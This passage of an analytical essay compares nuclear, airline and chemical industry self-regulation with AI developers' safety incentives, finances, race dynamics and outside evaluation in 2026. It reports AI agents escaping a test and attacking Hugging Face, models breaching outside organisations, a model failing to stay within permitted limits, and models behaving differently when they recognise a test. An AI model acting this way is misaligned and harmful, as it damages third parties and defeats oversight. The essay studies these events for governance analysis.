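King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this worked. They used the toxic emissions that American factories must report to the government, covering 3,606 chemical plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. For each plant they added up releases of 246 chemicals, giving more weight to the more poisonous ones. They then compared the total with what a plant of the same size in the same line of business would normally release that year. Their model was

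yearly improvement = βx + δ × membership + error

where x stands for size, earlier emissions, public visibility and other features of the company. If Responsible Care worked, δ should be positive.

δ was negative, so members improved more slowly than comparable non-members. When King and Lenox added a separate term for each company or plant, δ was no longer distinguishable from zero. That estimate relies only on companies that joined or left during the study, and few did, since membership grew only from 130 to 160. The evidence that members improved no faster than non-members is therefore stronger than the evidence that they improved more slowly.

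The companies that joined were larger, better known and more polluting than others in the same lines of business. Heavy polluters had the most to gain from the respectability of membership, and membership demanded little of them. After 1990, nonmembers cut their emissions faster than before, while members kept cutting at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that campaigners and regulators may have turned their attention to nonmembers. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully, which would make them look dirtier than they were relative to nonmembers.

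A later study with more years of data, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), found worse results. It followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and used statistical methods meant to account for companies choosing whether to join. Members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants owned by non-members. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so membership was associated with losing about four years' progress.

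The association changed the scheme by replacing the leadership, bringing in outside verification and designing a way to discipline companies that fell short, according to King in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* He thinks the changes have helped, and reports that members became more likely to have management systems that reduce toxic waste. The evidence on emissions is weaker. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) found in preliminary work that members' emissions fell relative to other plants' after outside certification began in 2005, but the pace of decline did not change and members still polluted more. Another draft of the analysis found no clear fall. Outside inspection may not be enough on its own if a bad result has little consequence for the company.

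### What the three schemes have in common

| Condition | INPO | Airline data sharing | Responsible Care in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common fate | An accident anywhere could close every plant | A crash frightens some passengers away from other airlines | Bhopal damaged every company's reputation |
| Sanctions | Embarrassment before peers; costlier insurance, or none | Few; reporters get protection from punishment | Expulsion, which the association never used |
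| A regulator behind the scheme | The NRC can close a plant | The FAA takes part and can make measures compulsory | None enforced the codes |
| Comparable technology | Two basic types of reactor | The same few models of aircraft | Plants making very different products |
| Few members | 26 chief executives in 2010 | Several dozen airlines, a handful of them very large | About 180 companies |

Common fate explains why companies set these schemes up, but not why only some of them work, because all three industries had it. It also gives a careless company a reason to rely on the others' efforts. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, calls this free riding, and also warns that poor performers may join to hide among better ones and that members may relax once they have joined. Responsible Care seems to have suffered from all three problems.

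Sanctions matter most when membership is expensive. Airlines need hardly any because reporting costs them little, whereas chemical companies had to pay for cleaner plants and could avoid doing so unnoticed. But the management scholars Barnett and King point out that antitrust law, which forbids rivals from acting together against competition, stops many industry bodies from controlling or penalising their members. INPO has relied on others to impose the heavier penalties. King and Lenox report that it has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

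Three cases can't show which of the other conditions is essential. The schemes with better records had a regulator behind them, similar equipment and fewer members, and the one that failed had none of these. The regulator looks the most important, because at Peach Bottom INPO had the other advantages for more than two years and still could not make the company act. Rees also attributes INPO's success partly to weak competition, which lasted through its first two decades because electricity prices were regulated. About half the industry has since lost that protection and INPO has survived, so weak competition probably helped more in establishing INPO than in sustaining it.

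### The new reactor companies

New reactor companies are now testing these conditions. Camacho reports that by April 2026 only one of the nine companies in the Department of Energy's pilot programme for new reactors, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Oklo hoped to join within the year. Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit before it knew how the NRC would oversee very small commercial reactors. Antares Nuclear and Valar Atomics did not reply to him.

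In June those two became the first companies in the pilot programme to start a chain reaction, according to Breakthrough Journal's *From Paper to Real-Life Reactors*. By early November five new designs had done so, according to the president of the American Nuclear Society in POWER Magazine's *A Syzygy in Nuclear Energy* (2026). In August the department added 13 projects from 12 companies to a follow-on programme (Patel 2026, *NRIC Adds 13 Projects to Nuclear Energy Launch Pad*).

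Staying out of INPO is not reckless at this stage. These are small test reactors, many running at little or no power, and most of the other companies have only designs on paper. INPO built its methods around large, water-cooled reactors, and its lessons from those may not apply to small ones with a different coolant. In April, INPO had 11 suppliers in its programme, including several newcomers, and had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more companies.

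Established utilities and start-ups do not share this risk equally, however. An accident at a start-up could turn the public against 95 existing reactors worth many billions of dollars, while the start-up's owners could lose only what they had invested. The utilities therefore have a strong reason to want start-ups in INPO, much stronger than the start-ups' reason to join. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that such companies question any cost that does not add directly to profit, and have not seen how INPO makes plants more reliable. Insurers, who look to INPO's standards, may change the start-ups' minds.

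The pilot reactors run under the Energy Department's authority, so the NRC does not yet regulate them as it regulates INPO's members. Companies that want to sell power commercially will generally need an NRC licence. Patel (2026), in *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data*, reports that since 22 October applicants may use test results from reactors run for the energy and war departments. That should avoid repeating tests, and it makes the quality of the Energy Department's oversight more important.

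The NRC is also cutting its inspections of existing plants. Nilsen (2026), in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has*, describes an internal proposal to reduce total inspection hours by 40%. Emergency preparedness would lose 56%, security 48%, radiation protection 38% and reactor safety 30%. The inspectors stationed at each plant would stay. Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, defended the cuts, arguing that inspections in mature programmes turn up few problems. But they may turn up few problems partly because owners take more care when they expect an inspector. A member of the NRC's staff also told Nilsen that inspectors had found significant problems the plants had missed.

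The NRC says annual inspections have averaged more than 1,900 hours since 2018, which must mean per plant. A 40% cut would leave about 1,140. INPO sends a team of 20 to each plant for two weeks every two years, or about 800 hours a year if they work 40-hour weeks, plus time studying the plant's data. However thorough these visits are, INPO would have to make more of them to replace the lost hours.

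In May the head of the industry's trade association described the 40% reduction as settled, according to POWER Magazine's *State of the Nuclear Industry 2026* (2026). By September the NRC had "rebaselined" its oversight of reactors, according to a letter from Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, the senior Democrats on the congressional panels that fund the agency (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). They asked for the safety analysis behind the NRC's changes, and asked how far a plant's performance would have to fall before the agency restored a requirement it had removed.

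## Are richer or less pressed AI developers more careful?

There is very little evidence on whether fewer, richer AI developers would be safer. A tax, licence or costly safety rule can drive smaller developers out of business, and defenders of such measures sometimes argue that this would be no great loss because the remaining companies would be safer. Money should help a developer pay for safety testing, but it gives little reason to hold back a model when a rival is close behind. In 2026, models from both profitable and loss-making developers broke into outside systems during tests, and developers of both kinds delayed products over safety.

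### What the companies earn and owe

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed a prospectus on 26 October 2026 and began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The prospectus was outsiders' first detailed look at the finances of a company that does little but develop AI. The table gives prospectus figures reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* and Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*. The first-quarter row is their half-year figures minus their second-quarter figures.

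| Period | Revenue | Operating profit | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $0.39bn | −$2.98bn | −772% |
| 2025 | $4.59bn | −$8.06bn | −176% |
| January to March 2026 | $4.73bn | −$1.67bn | −35% |
| April to June 2026 | $11.56bn | $0.97bn | 8% |

Anthropic's headline loss for the first half of 2026 was far larger, at $80.7bn, but $72.4bn of that was a non-cash accounting charge. The company had borrowed from investors who could convert their loans into shares, and as its value rose, so did the value of those loans.

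Operating margin, the usual measure in the airline studies, is almost useless for studying AI developers. The airlines' margins in Rose's sample typically differed by a few percentage points, whereas Anthropic's half-year margin rose by 180 points in one year. Applying Rose's coefficient to that rise would predict an implausible 83% fewer accidents. A young developer's margin mostly reflects how much it is spending now to earn money later.

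Anthropic's fixed commitments are more informative. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) counts about $630bn of contracts for computing power, of which Anthropic must pay 70%, or $441bn, whether or not it uses the capacity. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the total nearer $800bn. Anthropic had $131.7bn in cash and short-term investments at the end of June and raised roughly another $105bn by selling shares in November. Together these can cover a little over half of the $441bn, and the rest has to come from future revenue or new investors.

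Anthropic's customers mostly pay for what they use, and the company says in its prospectus that slower growth could strain its cash and raise the risk of default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Dionne and his co-authors found that debt distorted incentives most at airlines already in financial difficulty. Anthropic is far from financial difficulty today, but could fall into it quickly if growth stalled.

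Madsen's finding that airlines had the most accidents when they were close to their profit targets may also become relevant, because a listed company has to meet investors' expectations every quarter. Prospective buyers cut their estimate of Anthropic's value from as much as $2tn to between $1.4tn and $1.5tn after the company briefed them on its finances in October, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. Nobody has tested whether developers take more risks when they are close to a target.

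Less is public about OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and has no plans to list its shares before 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*. The Paypers, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI told investors in October that its revenue was running at $50bn a year. Press reports in September had put the figure near $70bn, so either number could be far off.

Google and Meta earn large profits from other businesses, but they also want outside money for AI. In June Google announced plans to raise $80bn, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Meta is seeking up to $95bn, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, raised $75bn when it listed in June. Even the richest developers have to keep investors convinced that the spending will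 pay off.

### Do careless models lose customers?

A reactor owner loses sales as soon as a fault stops the plant, and an AI developer also loses sales if its product keeps making mistakes. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that chatbots put off banks and other cautious customers by inventing facts, such as company policies that do not exist. A developer that solved this problem would gain a large advantage over its rivals, so he argues that competition should encourage a good deal of safety work on everyday errors.

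Customers have much less reason to punish a developer for harm to somebody else. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. The agents broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

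Neither company seems to have lost much business. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in the quarter that included its disclosure, to about $17bn, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge*. OpenAI told investors that its growth had sped up after it launched its GPT-6 Astra model in September, about seven weeks after the attack. Sales might have grown faster without the incidents. Anthropic's growth slowed from about 145% the quarter before, but Mowshowitz attributes this mainly to customers preferring rivals' models and to a dispute over how long Anthropic keeps their data. If he is right, customers can punish a developer within weeks for things that affect them.

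AI developers also face no regulator like the NRC, which could keep an unsafe plant closed for years. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), says that twelve companies published or updated plans for managing severe risks in 2025, but most such measures remain voluntary.

An accident at one developer could also hurt the others. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious incident involving any company's model could bring "public backlash, and sweeping regulatory responses". Companies going public tend to list every risk their lawyers can identify, so the warning is weak evidence of what managers fear. But the danger is real, as owners of other nuclear plants found after the accident at Three Mile Island.

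### Is there a profit stream to protect?

Shavell's argument that companies with few assets take too little care doesn't fit today's largest developers well. Trout asked in 2025 whether developers could pay $20bn in damages, roughly the most that insurers might cover for one company. He thought that Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta could easily pay, that smaller start-ups probably could not, and that Anthropic and OpenAI might be able to by raising more money. Anthropic could now pay that sum more than ten times over from its own funds. But a catastrophe could do far more than $20bn of damage, so Shavell's argument still applies to every developer in the worst cases.

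Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, argues that the law should require developers to buy insurance against catastrophes. Even so, he concludes that a lack of assets is not the industry's main problem. He doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave differently if their companies had to keep $20bn in the bank in case of an accident, because he thinks the race for customers matters more.

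Hausman expected owners of profitable reactors to take care because they had future profits to lose. By that reasoning, Anthropic ought to be very careful, since investors valued it at about $1.3tn after its first day of trading. But a delay can also cost more at a more valuable company. Suppose a company worth V can reduce its chance of ruin by p, at the price of a delay that hands rivals a share d of its value. It gains from the delay only if

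p × V > d × V

V cancels from both sides, so the decision is the same for a rich company and a poor one. The decision does depend on wealth if the safety measure costs a fixed sum. The table compares two invented companies that could each lower their chance of ruin by a tenth of a percentage point.

| | Company worth $10bn | Company worth $1,300bn |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the lower risk | $10m | $1.3bn |
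| A testing programme costs | $100m, so it declines | $100m, so it buys |
| A delay that loses 1% of its value costs | $100m, so it declines | $13bn, so it declines |

If this is right, richer developers should have larger safety teams and run more tests, but should be no slower to release models. A dominant company might lose a smaller share of its business from a delay, since its customers would have nowhere better to go. In that case, its lead over its rivals would make it careful, and its wealth would matter only if that wealth had paid for the lead.

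Developers seem to lose a lot from delay. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic's revenue grows by about 14% a month. If delaying a model set that growth back by a month, the company's revenue would be about 12% lower in every later month until growth levelled off, or roughly $0.7bn a month at its present size. A reactor that restarts after a stoppage sells as much power as before, so its owner does not suffer this lasting loss.

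Who bears the loss also matters. The managers who cut costs at Northeast Utilities stood to lose little from a shutdown. Anthropic's seven founders together own about 10% of the company and will control just over half of the votes, so they would lose a lot in a disaster. They would also gain enormously from winning the market, and owning a large stake doesn't help them judge which outcome is more likely.

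### A race that punishes caution

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams racing to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The chance of disaster is 1 − s, where s is the winner's level of safety. A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. They call e enmity, and it measures how much a team minds losing to a rival.

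Suppose that everyone knows how capable everyone else is, and that the leading team is ahead of the next by a lead L. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − L. Overtaking is then worth about s − L to the second team, while staying behind is worth s(1 − e). It overtakes if

s − L > s(1 − e), which is the same as s > L ÷ e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it sets its safety level to its lead divided by the enmity between teams, or to full safety if its lead is at least as large as the enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, it chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. Doubling the lead to 0.4 cuts the risk to 20%, and a lead of 0.5 removes it.

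The table applies this rule to teams whose capabilities fall at random between zero and a maximum. A higher maximum makes winning the race depend more on capability and less on cutting corners.

| Number of teams | Maximum capability 1, enmity 1 | Maximum capability 1, enmity 0.5 | Maximum capability 4, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 42% | 23% |
| 3 | 75% | 53% | 32% |
| 5 | 83% | 67% | 45% |

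These percentages show the direction of each effect but are not forecasts, because the scales of safety and capability are arbitrary. With more teams, someone is more likely to be close behind the leader, which raises the risk. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that teams take more risks when they know more about one another's capabilities, and AI developers reveal some of this by publishing their models' test scores.

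The model does not include money, so a rich team is safer only if its money buys a longer lead. Investors are financing several rivals at once. Distrust also adds risk, even if the distrustful team has good motives. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they feared it was not developing AI safely, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). In the model, a team that thinks its rivals are careless minds losing to them more and so accepts more risk itself. The model represents this only crudely, because a careless rival would also be more likely to cause a disaster.

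Real developers also sell a series of models and can catch up after falling behind. But in Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company's central plan is to have AI improve its own successors, and the company will lose to its rivals if that plan fails. If managers believe that an early lead will keep growing in this way, they may act as though the race had only one winner.

### When safety wins customers

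Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, considers a different kind of danger and reaches a more hopeful result. In his model, one provider supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency pays for the mistake. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for extra training data to make such errors rarer.

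Each agency weighs the cost of errors against the cost of training. Leaving aside what the provider does, it chooses the amount of safety training K that minimises

A × b ÷ K^β + λ × K

Here b is the cost of errors before any training, β is how quickly errors fall with more data, and λ is the price of the data. A is how much the agency's profit falls when its costs rise. Competition makes A larger than it would be if the industry acted as one, because an agency with higher costs also loses customers to its rivals. Part of what an agency gains from extra safety spending is business taken from those rivals, which doesn't benefit the industry as a whole.

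If m agencies offer services that are similar to a degree γ, between 0 and 1, each agency's A is (2 + γ(m − 2)) ÷ (2 − γ) times the industry's. The table uses γ = 0.5 and β = 1, and scales training so that 100 is the amount each agency would choose if there were two.

| Number of agencies | Training each agency chooses | Training that would be best for industry profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 87 |
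| 5 | 83 | 54 |
| 10 | 67 | 33 |

Competition leads agencies to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, and the gap widens as more of them compete. Yet each agency also spends less as the number of rivals grows, because it sells less and so has fewer sales to protect. Competition can therefore lower total safety spending even while that spending stays above the level that maximizes industry profit. Tsoy uses that level as the standard for how much agencies should spend, but it leaves out harm to the public, so spending above it is not necessarily more than society would want.

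The provider has a weaker incentive. In the basic model it pays nothing for accidents and gains from safety only by charging higher fees. It has to bargain over those fees, so it receives only part of what its safety work is worth to its customers. Suppose customers pay a flat subscription, the provider gets half of the gains from each deal, and the benefit of its training grows with the square root of what it spends, as in Tsoy's formula. The provider then spends a quarter of what would be best for the industry. The customers would all be better off if they all paid it to do more, but no single customer has enough reason to do so.

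Armstrong's model and Tsoy's reach different conclusions mainly because they describe different harms. In Tsoy's model, a business bears the losses from its own chatbot's mistakes, so safety helps it compete. In Armstrong's, everyone suffers from a disaster, whichever team caused it, and safety work takes time that a team needs to win. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and assumes a single provider, so his result doesn't show whether providers racing one another would neglect safety. Armstrong's model leaves out customers.

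Trout makes the same distinction between everyday errors and catastrophes, and offers some evidence that developers neglect the risk of catastrophes. Employees and journalists have described leading companies rushing their tests for dangerous abilities, or running them only after release. In a survey of machine-learning researchers, 70% wanted safety research to have more priority. Fewer said "much more" when the examples included everyday problems such as biased decisions. The survey measured researchers' opinions, not company spending, so it supports Trout's claim only weakly.

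### Do safety ratings follow money?

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that called in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful models, grades developers in its *AI Safety Index*. A panel of outside experts judges their published policies, test results and answers to a questionnaire. The table shows the July 2025 grades alongside Trout's account of the companies' finances at about the same time.

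| Developer | Finances in mid-2025 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Worth about $60bn, making losses | C+ |
| OpenAI | Worth about $300bn, making losses | C |
| Google | Worth over $1tn, very profitable | C− |
| xAI | Worth about $80bn, revenue about $100m a year | D |
| Meta | Worth over $1tn, very profitable | D |

The developer with the lowest value had the best grade. Across the five, the rank correlation between value and grade is about −0.4, so the more valuable companies tended to score slightly worse. This correlation is not statistically significant, because with only five companies the two rankings would have to match perfectly or be exactly reversed.

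Two smaller Chinese developers, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek, each got an F. Including them would make size look more helpful to safety, but the index rewards companies for publishing their policies, and Chinese companies publish less about theirs. Uneven reporting also distorted Rose's incident data, but in this index it makes the more open companies look safer.

Anthropic's grade probably has more to do with the people who founded it than with its finances. Rose could compare each airline with its own record in other years, but AI developers have too few comparable years for that. Their models also change so much from year to year that a company's record for 2024 is weak evidence of how carefully it handled the far more capable models of 2026.

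### The promises and pauses of 2026

Anthropic had promised to stop developing models if it could not make them safe enough. In February 2026 it dropped that promise for cases where it has no significant lead over a competitor (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). The new rule closely resembles Armstrong's model, in which the leading team chooses full safety only if it is far enough ahead. Mowshowitz also concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down on its own.

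Several developers did hold back later that year, for limited periods or for particular products:

- OpenAI stopped some of the training that prepares its models for release for two weeks in August, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026).
- Anthropic suspended its outside hacking tests and paused some riskier kinds of training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).
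- Meta delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).
- OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept within its permitted limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

The developers on this list have very different finances. Meta could easily afford a delay. OpenAI was trying to raise money from investors when it gave up a release that it presumably expected to bring in revenue. This suggests that a company under commercial pressure will sometimes stop. But OpenAI's pauses followed an attack that had become public, when continuing as before might have led the government to intervene. They are therefore weak evidence of what it would do about a problem only its own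 staff knew about.

The break-ins don't follow the companies' finances either. Models from Google and Meta, two of the most profitable companies in the world, have also broken into outside systems during tests. So a wealthy developer can run a badly contained test, just as British Energy ran short of experts while making large profits.

Nobody can turn these incidents into accident rates, because no one publishes how many risky tests each developer ran or how capable the models were. Researchers can compare airlines because they know how many flights each one made. A company that tests its models hard for hacking skills will have more chances of an escape than one that barely tests them, and it will probably notice more of the escapes that happen. *The International AI Safety Report* adds that models increasingly behave differently when they recognise a test, so passing a test may be weaker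 evidence of safety than it used to be.

Anthropic's history can support either answer. It weakened its promise in February, in a quarter when it was losing money, and paused risky training in August, when it was making an adjusted profit. This suggests that it became more careful as its finances improved. But it had far more money in February than in 2023, when it first made the promise, so over that longer period it weakened the promise as it grew richer.

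Data from a few companies can disprove a sweeping claim, such as that profitable developers do not lose control of their models, but cannot show how much profits reduce the risk, if at all. Even Rose's 726 airline-years of data gave only an imprecise estimate.

### Would fewer developers be safer?

A fixed cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. A licence that cost $50m a year would take less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue at its present rate. Trout puts the revenue of Cohere, a Canadian developer, at about $100m a year in mid-2025, so the same licence would take half of it.

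However, closing companies like Cohere would do little to slow the race. In Armstrong's model with known capabilities, the leader's safety depends only on its lead over the second team, so removing teams far behind changes nothing. A merger between the two leading developers, or a rule that stopped the second from catching up, could lengthen that lead. Both are much bigger steps than a licence fee, and a national government could not impose them on foreign rivals.

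Concentration can also reduce safety in Tsoy's model. Competition gives the businesses that use AI models a reason to offer safer products than their rivals. Mergers would weaken that incentive, although each remaining firm might spend more on safety because it sold more. Market power might help among the providers of the models, because a provider that can charge more for safety keeps more of the value that safety creates. Tsoy's result, which applies only to everyday errors, therefore gives limited support to having a few strong providers, as long as many businesses compete to use their models.

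Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Monoliths* that a concentrated market makes AI developers careless. In their view, developers expect the maker of the best general model to capture most of the market, which gives them an incentive to test too little and play down risks so they can release models sooner. They propose sending each question to whichever of many specialised models suits it best. The lead authors work for a company that sells this kind of service, and they assert the effect on testing without measuring it.

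Their argument and the case for fewer developers can both be partly right. The hope of dominating the market gives companies a reason to rush, and a company that already dominated it would have less need to rush. Policies that promise large profits to the last few companies left could therefore make developers less careful for years before they made anyone safer. A developer that governments and businesses depended on might also fear a disaster less, because it could expect a rescue like British Energy's in 2002.

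## Could AI developers police one another as nuclear operators do?

In 2026 the largest American AI developers began to let outsiders inspect their work, but nothing they have set up works like INPO. Unlike reactor owners, AI developers choose their own evaluators and negotiate what each one may see, and no American agency can close an unsafe developer as the NRC can close a reactor. Developers also compete for the same customers, and competition law limits the agreements they may make. They could copy the airlines' system of pooling incident data more easily than they could copy INPO.

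### What developers have agreed to

The oldest joint body is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that several developers founded in 2023. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The forum funds outside research but does not inspect anyone. In 2025 its members agreed to share some safety information, though they have published few details. The closest thing to a peer evaluation came that year, when OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's released models, though neither saw how the other had trained them.

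In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators employee-level access, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic began in October with six staff from METR, the non-profit that had investigated the Hugging Face attack. They have office space, company hardware and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can remove only certain information, such as customer data and some details of model design, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Other evaluators get less, and SecureBio, a biosafety non-profit, needs Anthropic's permission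 to publish.

These terms are much better than METR's earlier ones. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company document they were assessing, which dated from August, and Anthropic could veto publication. They report that Anthropic removed nothing and that they did not change their conclusions. But a reviewer who knows the company can block a report has a reason to be tactful, even if it never does.

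OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. Their access is narrower than METR's at Anthropic, and some of it is temporary:

- Apollo Research has six people inside the company for four months. They are studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains.
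- METR will look for bad behaviour that OpenAI may have missed in one very large training run.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

All this inspection is voluntary, and so is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to receive the findings and see that managers fix the problems.

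The accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that it does not say who is qualified to conduct the audits or what counts as independence, so two companies could both comply with audits of very different quality. Her firm sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but she describes the gap accurately.

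California has gone further than the accord by making some duties compulsory. Its 2025 law on frontier AI requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. They must also say how they use outside evaluators, but the law does not make them hire any.

| Arrangement | Who inspects | Who sees the findings | What happens to a developer that does badly |
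|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Nobody | Members share some information | No set penalty |
| Anthropic's evaluators | METR, with narrower reviews by others | The public, apart from limited removals | Bad publicity |
| OpenAI's assessors | Four organisations, each with a set topic | The public, in part | Bad publicity |
| White House accord | An auditor the company chooses | A committee of the company's board | The board should see that managers fix the problem |
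| California's 2025 law | Nobody; companies report on themselves | The state, and the public in part | Fines of up to $1m per violation |

Most of a company's directors do not receive its INPO grades, a weakness that the accord's board committee could remedy. But a committee has less power where one person controls the votes. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta, so its directors could not easily replace him.

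### Can outsiders inspect a company on its own terms?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. He points out that METR acknowledges its staff's strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre where some of those employees also have desks. He thinks METR would probably have to step aside under the standards of financial auditing.

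This objection is not decisive on its own, because INPO is far closer to the companies it inspects, which pay for it and lend it staff, and it still reported the decline at Peach Bottom. METR also has other sources of money. It says it raised about $71m in commitments in the six months to August, compared with INPO's annual budget of $99m in 2010. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold its shares or depend on it financially.

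Gyges' stronger point is that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place permanent examiners inside the largest banks. But a bank cannot dismiss its examiners, and they report to an agency that can punish the bank.

Another complaint is that METR's team is too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," says Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Krell compares METR's team with the large teams that examine banks, which is fairer than comparing it with nuclear inspectors. Six people working 1,800 hours a year each provide 10,800 hours, more than the roughly 800 hours a year per plant that INPO's visits take or the 1,900 that the NRC's inspections take. But a reactor changes little between visits,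 whereas a developer keeps training new models, and METR has to devise its own tests as well as read the company's records.

Critics of OpenAI's programme care more about who the assessors can talk to. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem able to speak to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee approaches Apollo without having been approved by OpenAI in advance, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

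Apollo's publishing terms, quoted at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), are a compromise. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings simply because they are unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, letting readers know that something is missing, though not what it is.

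At Millstone, the most important warning came from George Galatis, an engineer whose managers did not want to hear it. Inspectors who could speak only to approved staff might never have met him. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees. Two of them say they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), while OpenAI says that all three broke its rules on sensitive information. Either way, other employees may now hesitate to talk to evaluators. The NRC could fine Northeast Utilities for harassing an engineer, but evaluators have no such power to protect their sources.

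### Why INPO is hard to copy

Trout describes an "AI Three Mile Island" as a threat to the reputation of every AI developer, much like the threat that led reactor owners to form INPO. So far the damage has mostly stayed with the company responsible. In November California sued OpenAI alone, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

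AI developers also lose more by helping a rival. In the earlier example of the reactor owner, advice that cost $120,000 a year in lost income was worth giving if it cut the risk of a $5bn loss by 0.0024 percentage points. Suppose that a developer's advice lets a rival release a model sooner, which costs the developer $1bn in sales, and that a catastrophe at the rival would cost it $500bn. Then the advice has to cut the risk by

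$1bn ÷ $500bn = 0.2 percentage points

That is about 80 times as much as in the reactor example. The figures are invented, but developers that compete directly for customers will usually need a larger safety benefit than reactor owners do to make sharing what they know worthwhile.

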